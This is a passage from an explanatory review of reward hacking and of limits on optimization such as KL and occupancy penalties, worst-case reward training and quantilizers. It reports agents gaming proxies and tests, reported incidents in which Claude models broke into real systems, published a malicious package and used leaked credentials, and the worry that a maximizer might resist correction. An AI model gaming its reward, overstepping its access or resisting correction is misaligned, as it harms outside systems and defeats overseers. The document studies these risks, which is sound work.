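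The resulting training objective is to maximize the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, where $\lambda$ is the proxy's standard deviation times $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. The theorem does not guarantee that training on this objective will find an improvement. For any correlation below 1, Laidlaw and colleagues construct a task in which some policy improves both rewards but no policy has a lower bound above zero.

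Knowing the correlation $r$ is the harder problem. Like the angle in Karwowski and colleagues' stopping rule, $r$ depends on events too rare to show up in ordinary checks. A one-in-a-million disaster that the proxy overlooks can lower $r$ from 1 to about 0.01. Developers who had seen only ordinary steps would take $r$ to be 1, set $\lambda$ to zero, and use no penalty.

### What the impossibility result excludes

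Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that penalties on action distributions cannot give the same kind of guarantee. The result covers any penalty that is an increasing function of the average *f-divergence* per discounted step. F-divergences include KL and chi-squared divergence. For every such penalty and every correlation below 1, in some environment a policy can improve the penalized objective while earning less true reward than the reference policy.

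The proof uses four states. In two of them, the proxy is correct and the agent's actions make no difference. The other two are a good state and a bad state, and the proxy ranks the bad one higher. An agent that starts in this pair nearly always starts in the good state, and at each step it can stay there or move permanently to the bad one. The reference policy moves with probability $1-\gamma$, and the new policy moves with twice that probability.

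With $\gamma = 0.999$ and a correlation of 0.5, the agent's chance of moving rises from 0.1% to 0.2% per step. The average divergence is only about 0.00003 nats per step, yet true reward falls by 0.083 standard deviations and proxy reward rises by the same amount. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the average divergence shrinks to zero but the loss hardly changes. The effect is large because the agent has many chances to make an irreversible move.

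In the theorem, the penalty is fixed first, and the environment is then chosen with runs long enough to make that penalty ineffective. At $\gamma = 0.999$, the effective length of a run is 1,000 steps, so the KL divergence summed over the run is about 0.03 nats. That sum does not vanish as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The theorem therefore rules out guarantees based on the average distance per step when developers set the penalty without regard to the length of the task. It does not rule out guarantees based on the summed KL divergence, which limits the change in occupancy by the inequality above. If the true reward is bounded, this also limits how far it can fall.

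### Tests on five tasks

Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties on five tasks. The first was Pan and colleagues' motorway task. In the second, the agent set lockdown rules in a simulated pandemic, and the proxy left out their political consequences. In the third, it gave insulin to simulated patients with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy gave the cost of insulin more weight than the patient's health. The fourth was a chat task with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy and an 8-billion-parameter one as the true reward. In the fifth, a robot watered tomatoes in a small grid, and the proxy also rewarded it for standing in a sprinkler, where every tomato looked watered to it.

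Nobody can calculate occupancy measures exactly for tasks of this size, so the team trained a second network, called a *discriminator*, to distinguish the current policy's states and actions from the reference policy's. A perfectly trained discriminator outputs the log-ratio of the two occupancy measures, which the training code can use to compute the penalty. The team calls this method *occupancy-regularized policy optimization*, or ORPO.

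The table gives the median true reward over five training runs at the best penalty strength for each method. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands, and higher is better throughout.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chat | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
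| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL penalty on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
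| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The glucose task is the clearest example of the objection. A policy whose actions stayed close to the reference policy's gave patients slightly less insulin. This saved money but left their glucose levels far outside the healthy range. Neither penalty on actions produced a policy that beat the reference policy's median at any strength the team tried. The chi-squared penalty on states and actions closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and a policy trained on the true reward.

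The action penalties may have failed in these experiments because a penalty strong enough to stop the drift in glucose also prevented useful changes in dosing. Averaging per step cannot explain the failure, since replacing the average with a sum only multiplies the penalty by a constant, and the team tuned the penalty's strength separately for each method.

Results on the other tasks were more mixed. In the traffic task, action penalties already achieved most of the possible gain, and a chi-squared penalty on states alone did much worse. In the pandemic task, the best occupancy penalty closed only 21% of the gap. In the chat task, action distance and occupancy distance are the same, so the only comparison is between KL and chi-squared divergence. Laidlaw and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare the trained models' answers with the reference policy's. The median win rates were similar, at 51.5%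 for KL and 52.8% for chi-squared. But the five KL runs ranged from 11.9% to 53.8%, because one ended in reward hacking, while the chi-squared runs all fell between 52.0% and 54.0%.

The team also chose the best penalty strength by looking at the true reward, which developers normally cannot do, and a wrong choice could make the result much worse. In the traffic task, lowering the coefficient of the chi-squared penalty on actions from 0.0001 to 0.00004 reduced the median true reward from −1.29 to −50.84. The occupancy version still worked at 0.00004 but also failed at 0.00001.

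### What occupancy leaves out

The size of an occupancy penalty depends on what the description of the state includes. In the bank-transfer example, suppose the state records whether the money has gone. Over the 1,000 steps, the agent spends on average 37% of its time in states where the money has gone, compared with 0.05% under the reference policy, and the chi-squared divergence is about 270. If the state does not record the transfer, the agent carries on as before and could make another. Transfers then take up only 0.1% of the agent's steps, and the divergence is about 1. An agent whose actions affect people or computers outside its simulator could therefore do serious harm while its measured distance from the reference policy stays small.

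The discriminator adds its own errors. To keep training stable, Laidlaw and colleagues capped the penalty for any one state and action, so a high enough proxy reward could outweigh it. For the glucose task, they used batches of 100,000 steps. If the reference policy takes an action at one step in a million, that action would be missing from 90% of reference batches of that size. Without an example of the reference policy taking the action, the discriminator could not estimate the ratio accurately.

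### Training against the worst true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst true reward that has correlation $r$ with the proxy. After scaling, any such reward equals $r$ times the proxy plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with it. An adversary can choose only the remainder, and the worst choice is the one whose average falls fastest as the policy moves. The guaranteed gain in true reward is then

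$$r\,\tilde g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\;\sqrt{\chi^2(\mu_\pi \,\|\, \mu_{\mathrm{ref}}) - \tilde g^{\,2}}$$

This is the exact worst case, so it is never lower than the earlier bound. For the policy that gained 0.8 on the proxy at a chi-squared divergence of 1, it guarantees a gain of 0.46 instead of 0.40. However, both expressions are positive exactly when $\tilde g$ exceeds $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$, so they prove the same policies safe. The new formula gives a more accurate figure for the guaranteed gain, and training on it can lead to a different policy.

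Liu, Sun and Zheng found that policies trained with the original version of ORPO still reached states and actions that the reference policy never visits, where the theorem gives no guarantee. The original code updated the discriminator only a few times per round, so its estimates of the ratio were poor. Training it more thoroughly greatly reduced these visits. But this takes many samples, because the error bound they prove shrinks only with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as many. They detected no such visits in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but warn that the discriminator may have missed rare ones.

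Their policies had better worst-case rewards than ORPO's and were still competitive on true reward. They also tested the policies on 1,000 sampled reward functions at each of several correlations. In the traffic and pandemic tasks, their main method earned higher average rewards than ORPO and varied less over a wide range of correlations. A second version assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and distance between cars. It did best when that assumption was correct but lost much of its advantage when the true reward depended on a feature missing from training.

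Two choices limit what these results show about rare disasters. The team had to pick $r$ by trying several values, settling on 0.3 for traffic and 0.9 for glucose, and they acknowledge that nobody has a principled way to choose it. When they calculated worst-case rewards, they also left out runs that reached states the reference policy never visits, and separately reported how often such states occurred. They had little alternative because the worst-case reward in those states has no lower limit, but those runs matter most to the objection.

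### Agents on real systems

Incidents in 2026 show how much harm a few actions in a long run can do. In September, Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real systems during security tests, after being wrongly told in the test instructions that they had no internet access. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours. In one run of about 1,880 actions, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and then used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. When Anthropic recreated parts of the incidents in simulation, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models about 30% of the time. If developers used any of these models as a reference policy for similar tasks, severely harmful actions would already be common at distance zero.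 *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes less severe cases with minimal real-world impact, including some in which Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website. For the September assessment, Anthropic read the models' reasoning, questioned them further, replayed edited transcripts and examined their internal activity. None of these methods measures distance from a reference policy, so the incidents are evidence of what single actions can do, but not of whether a limit on distance would have prevented them.

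## Whether more capable optimizers escape the limit

The earlier bounds hold for every policy within the stated distance, whatever process produced it. A more capable optimizer can't exceed them, but it can get closer to the worst case they allow. Capability also affects the reference policy, because developers usually start from the best model they have. If a more capable reference policy is more likely to succeed at a harmful plan, the bounds allow more harm at the same distance.

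### Better search at the same distance

In the earlier example, the reference policy gives an excellent answer 10% of the time and causes a disaster once in a million answers, while the proxy scores excellent answers 1 and the disaster 10. Under a KL budget of 1 nat, the policy with the highest proxy reward causes the disaster in 8.7% of its answers. An optimizer that trains on 10,000 sampled answers has a 99% chance of never sampling the disaster. In that case, training will probably make the disaster rarer, along with ordinary answers. An optimizer that samples ten million answers, or can work out which answers the proxy would score highest, could produce a policy with a disaster rate close to 8.7%.

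Both optimizers stay within the same budget, so a good record with the weaker one is poor evidence about the stronger one. A stricter limit leaves less room for their harm to differ, since a maximum ratio of $e$ would hold both to at most 2.7 disasters per million answers.

Experiments have given mixed results on whether more capable models exploit flawed proxies more. In Pan and colleagues' simulations, true reward fell for five of nine proxies as the networks grew. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that training on a visible reward in small grid worlds raised that reward but did not improve hidden safety performance, and sometimes worsened it. This pattern held for models of up to 14 billion parameters.

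*SpecBench* (2026) found the opposite trend in long coding tasks. Weak and strong models both passed nearly all the tests they could see, but stronger models did better on hidden tests of the same specification. They were better at working out what the visible tests were for, and relied less on brittle code written for particular tests. The gap between visible and hidden test scores never closed completely, even for the strongest models. In coding, one way to score well on the proxy is to write a program that works, and more capable agents are better at that. But the paper compares average gaps, so it doesn't show how often a strong agent would use a rare and very harmful exploit.

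### A more capable reference policy

In an invented example, a useful plan and a harmful plan each take 20 steps. The reference policy attempts the useful plan in nearly every run and the harmful plan in 1 run out of 10,000. A weak model completes each step 50% of the time, and a strong model 95% of the time. Both models attempt the harmful plan equally often.

| | Weak reference policy | Strong reference policy |
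|---|---|---|
| Useful plan succeeds | 1 run in a million | 36% of runs |
| Harmful plan succeeds | 1 run in 10 billion | 1 run in 28,000 |
| Ceiling on harmful plan, KL budget of 1 nat | 5.2% | 14% |
| Ceiling on harmful plan, maximum ratio of 100 | 1 run in 100 million | 1 run in 280 |
| Maximum ratio needed for the useful plan to succeed 90% of the time | 940,000 | 2.5 |
| Ceiling on harmful plan at that ratio | 1 run in 11,000 | 1 run in 11,000 |

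If developers switch to the stronger model and keep a maximum ratio of 100, the ceiling on harm rises by a factor of more than 300,000. The ceiling under a KL limit rises much less, but only because it was already high. However, the stronger model needs far less optimization to be useful. If developers tighten the limit accordingly, the ceiling on harm is the same for both models, because it depends on how common successful harmful plans are relative to successful useful ones.

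Greater capability therefore weakens the protection for a given level of usefulness if it makes harmful plans more common relative to useful ones. This could happen if a stronger model produces harmful plans that a weaker one would never attempt. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) probed models for signs of the ability to predict and exploit a flawed evaluator. In three model families with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the instruction-tuned version scored higher than the base version, with Llama 3 rising from 0.65 to 0.82. Visible hacking appeared only in models that also showed this ability. The paper suggests that safety training can partly suppress the hacking without removing the ability. Training can also make a model less inclined to cause harm. In Anthropic's simulations, two models newer than Claude Mythos 5 were willing to take severely harmful actions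 much less often.

### How much information a safe objective needs

Designers could try to improve the proxy instead of limiting the optimizer. Marklund and colleagues argue in their March 2026 paper that no realistic amount of improvement is enough for a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective.

Its definition of catastrophe uses two reference points. The *contemporary value*, $V_0$, is the best average true reward from a policy chosen without information about the environment or the designers' preferences. For example, a robot controlled by an untrained network falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The *primordial value*, $\bar V$, is the best average true reward from a fully capable agent that pursues a goal unrelated to human preferences. Such an agent might rearrange the world completely, so Marklund and colleagues expect $\bar V$ to be near zero and far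 below $V_0$. Performance is catastrophic if it falls below a threshold $V^\dagger$, which can lie anywhere from $\varepsilon = \bar V + \bar\sigma/2$ up to $V_0$, where $\bar\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true reward under the unrelated goal.

Now suppose an agent knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a proxy that scores only outcomes. To avoid catastrophe, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

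$$\frac{1}{\alpha}\left[V^\dagger \log_2\frac{V^\dagger}{\varepsilon} + (1-V^\dagger)\log_2\frac{1-V^\dagger}{1-\varepsilon}\right]$$

The bracket is the two-outcome KL divergence used earlier, in bits. The *attainability* $\alpha$ is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a fully informed agent could bring about any one chosen outcome.

The proof relies on no single outcome having an average probability above $\alpha$, which means the agent's results must cover at least $1/\alpha$ different outcomes. The average true reward can reach $V^\dagger$ only if the outcomes that the proxy ranks highest are good. The theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so the proxy needs separate information about each.

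The paper explains the bracket with a toy case in which each outcome is safe or unsafe independently of the others. If one outcome in 1,024 is safe, identifying a safe one takes 10 bits. With $V^\dagger = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon = 1/1{,}024$, the bracket is about 4 bits. When safe outcomes are very rare, the bracket is approximately $V^\dagger$ times the number of bits needed to identify one.

The factor $1/\alpha$ appears because any given safe outcome may be unattainable, so the designers need a list of alternatives. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, the list needs about a million entries and the proxy needs about 4 million bits. That is only half a megabyte, but a human comparison of two answers supplies at most one bit. Reward models built on language models also learn about preferences from ordinary text, which makes the requirement easier to meet.

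For the coding agent that runs an electricity grid, an outcome is the whole future record of prompts, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one record might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of records. These are illustrative guesses, but if they are roughly right, no designer could supply that much information. An agent acting at random would be much safer, because it would struggle even to write a code change the grid's operators would accept.

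### Testing the assumptions

Independence between outcomes is a very strong assumption. Under it, two records of the grid that differed by one log entry would have unrelated true rewards, and the agent would learn nothing about one from approval of the other. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to outcomes that fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same true reward, and rewards are independent across groups. The formula is unchanged, except that $\alpha$ is now the attainability of a group.

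They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable. But their calculation assumes a deterministic environment in which an agent can reach either every outcome in a group or none. If a group instead had a million outcomes, each attainable one time in a million, independently of the others, the agent could reach at least one of them 63% of the time. The multiplier would fall from a million to 1.6, and the proxy in the example would need about 6 bits instead of 4 million. Real environments probably lie between these cases, so the theorem doesn't settle whether a safe objective is out of reach.

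The theorem also assumes that the designers fix the objective before the agent learns about its environment. If they could update it later, they could correct the agent as they watched it. The agent could also ask about outcomes it was unsure of or learn about preferences from its surroundings. Marklund and colleagues list such updates as a possible remedy, but don't know when they would prevent catastrophe.

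Real agents also lack perfect knowledge of their environment and don't find exact optima. The paper interprets KL penalties and early stopping as ways to limit how much an agent learns about its environment. The theorem doesn't cover an agent trained with a KL penalty, because the penalty depends on the policy as well as the outcome.

### Goldilocks' Law

The same paper proves that a constrained agent can beat the contemporary value even with a very poor proxy, a result it calls *Goldilocks' Law*. Let $P_0$ be the uniform distribution over the best uninformed policies. The agent maximizes $\lambda$ times the proxy reward minus the KL divergence from $P_0$. This $\lambda$ is $1/\beta$ in the earlier notation, so the solution is the same exponential reweighting. At $\lambda = 0$ the agent follows $P_0$, and as $\lambda$ increases from there, average true reward changes at the rate

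$$\left.\frac{dV}{d\lambda}\right|_{\lambda=0} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Cov}_{P_0}(\text{proxy value},\ \text{true value})\big]$$

The covariance is taken across the baseline policies and then averaged over possible environments and preferences, so a little optimization helps if policies with a higher proxy value also tend to have a higher true value. For the proof, Marklund and colleagues build a proxy by multiplying the true reward by a small number $\eta$ and adding independent noise. The covariance is then $\eta$ times the variance of true value among the baseline policies, which is positive if some of them are better than others. A smaller $\eta$ leaves less information in the proxy, but the covariance stays above zero.

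The gain can be very small. Suppose two baseline policies have true values of 0.4 and 0.6, each leads to a single outcome, and nobody knows which is better. With $\eta = 0.1$ and noise with a standard deviation of 1, the average true value starts at 0.5 and rises at first by 0.001 per unit of $\lambda$. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the gain is about 0.0001 and the average distance is about 0.0025 nats.

The theorem leaves open how to find a suitable proxy and strength of optimization, and it doesn't apply to every proxy. In the earlier example, suppose the true reward is 1 for an excellent answer, 0 for an ordinary one, and −100,000 for the disaster. A developer whose samples contain no disaster would measure a covariance of 0.09 between the proxy and the true reward, and would expect light optimization to help. Including the disaster makes the covariance about −0.9, so even the slightest optimization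 does harm, and the best choice is not to optimize.

The theorem's baseline is also safer than a real reference policy. It is harmless because it is uninformed, but a language model trained on human text may already be able to do serious damage.

### A worse result and a catastrophic one

The March definition allows a threshold as high as $V_0$, so the smallest loss could count as a catastrophe. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, later proposed a scale that separates the two. Its upper reference point is the *baseline value*, $V^{\varnothing}$, which is the value if the designers deploy no agent. A robot that knocks over a vase brings the result below this value, but that is hardly a catastrophe. The lower reference point is the *orthogonal value*, $V^{\perp}$, the value of a course of events unrelated to human preferences. Formally, these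 events follow the distribution that the shortest program can describe. Performance $V$ is *η-catastrophic* if

$$V \le V^{\varnothing} - \eta\,(V^{\varnothing} - V^{\perp})$$

This $\eta$ measures, from 0 to 1, how much of the benefit of human activity the agent has undone. In the paper's simple grid world, the baseline value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the starting state and 3.7 from further human improvements. The orthogonal value is 0, so an agent that achieves a value of 7.7 has undone about 1% of the benefit, and one that achieves 3.9 has undone half.

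A second example uses the computer game Minecraft, in which players build with blocks. If random blocks replaced a city that someone had spent years building, the loss would be catastrophic by this definition. A city of buildings shaped like giant spiders might be even worse for a designer with a phobia of spiders, but an agent would be unlikely to build one unless it was malicious. Cross and colleagues reserve the unqualified word "catastrophic" for the worst possible value. Marklund and colleagues consider that standard unsuitable for an agent that does harm only as a side effect of another goal. They also reject their own earlier lower reference point, the primordial value, because it depends on what a capable agent with an unrelated goal would do.

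Whether full optimization makes things worse than before also depends on how good things were at the start. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives an example with two goods, happiness $x$ and beauty $y$. True value is $x + y$, the proxy is $x$ alone, and limited resources require $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Maximizing the proxy leads to about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty, which is a loss for someone who starts with 3 units of each but a small gain for someone who starts with 2 of each.

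The later definition uses average performance, so it does not distinguish a small chance of disaster from a small, certain loss. An agent with a 1% chance of undoing everything, and otherwise no effect, gets the same $\eta$ of 0.01 as one that is certain to undo 1%. The definition also compares an agent with having no agent, whereas distance bounds compare a policy with the reference policy, which could itself be worse than having no agent.

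### The cost of a safe distance

Marklund and colleagues point out that designers can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. A strict distance limit could rule out such a discovery. If the reference policy finds a cure once in a trillion attempts, making it succeed half the time means raising that probability by a factor of 500 billion, which requires a KL divergence of at least 13.1 nats. A limit on the probability ratio loose enough to allow this could also let the agent carry out with certainty any harmful plan that the reference policy carries out more than once in 500 billion attempts.

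Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers quantilizers and *satisficers*, agents that take the first action whose value exceeds some threshold. It concludes that limiting the amount of optimization is unlikely to be worthwhile, because such limits restrict an agent's planning and execution everywhere, including where strong optimization would be safe. This conclusion is about limits on a system while it runs, so it applies more directly to quantilizers and best-of-n than to KL penalties in training. DeepMind doesn't support it with measurements, and acknowledges that most of the optimization-limiting designs it discusses are untested on frontier systems.

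Training experiments show that keeping a model close to its starting point can reduce its performance. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that a KL coefficient of 0.04 delayed the collapse of a mathematics model but substantially reduced its accuracy, because the model stayed too close to its starting point. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) found a similar trade-off in summarization. It argues that a KL penalty controls how far a policy moves, but not in which direction. Its method, which suppresses updates where the reward model is unreliable, reached a higher peak gold reward at a moderate distance. Both papers measure average performance, so their results don't show how well a limit protects against rare disasters.

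Cross and colleagues defend limited optimization because they doubt that designers can make a proxy safe by testing it. They prove that even a proxy that includes everything people value can fail badly if it weights those things wrongly. In their example, a restaurant's agent values meals served and customer satisfaction, but sacrifices satisfaction completely to serve more meals. They fear that a very capable optimizer could get out of control without warning. They also expect quantilizers to be easier to redirect once people discover a mistake, whereas a maximizer might resist correction.

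Demski and Garrabrant see merit in both positions. They compare quantilizing to picking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple, where the pick is safe even if nobody checks any particular apple. But they ask where trusted distributions come from. They also warn that selecting harder would appear to improve performance while the risk grew, until the system failed, perhaps suddenly.

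DeepMind is more hopeful about limiting how far ahead an agent learns to plan. A coding agent that writes its own tests could learn to write easy ones so that its code passes. In *myopic training*, an overseer rewards tests that look useful, and the reward for the code doesn't influence how the agent learns to write tests. This can prevent the exploit even if the overseer doesn't notice it, though a naive version could leave the agent unable to make long-term plans. DeepMind also suggests giving systems well-defined tasks and limited resources. It argues that this loses little value, because work such as finding cures needs expertise but rarely full autonomy.

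The more often the reference policy already does what developers want, the less a distance limit reduces usefulness. In the 20-step example, a maximum ratio of 2.5 is enough for the strong model to succeed 90% of the time, so a strict limit reduces its usefulness little. The weak model needs a ratio of 940,000, so a strict limit would make it useless. DeepMind's objection is most convincing for tasks that the reference policy almost never completes. But those tasks also require the loosest limits, so developers who relax a limit to gain usefulness get much weaker protection against any harmful plan the reference policy might carry out.
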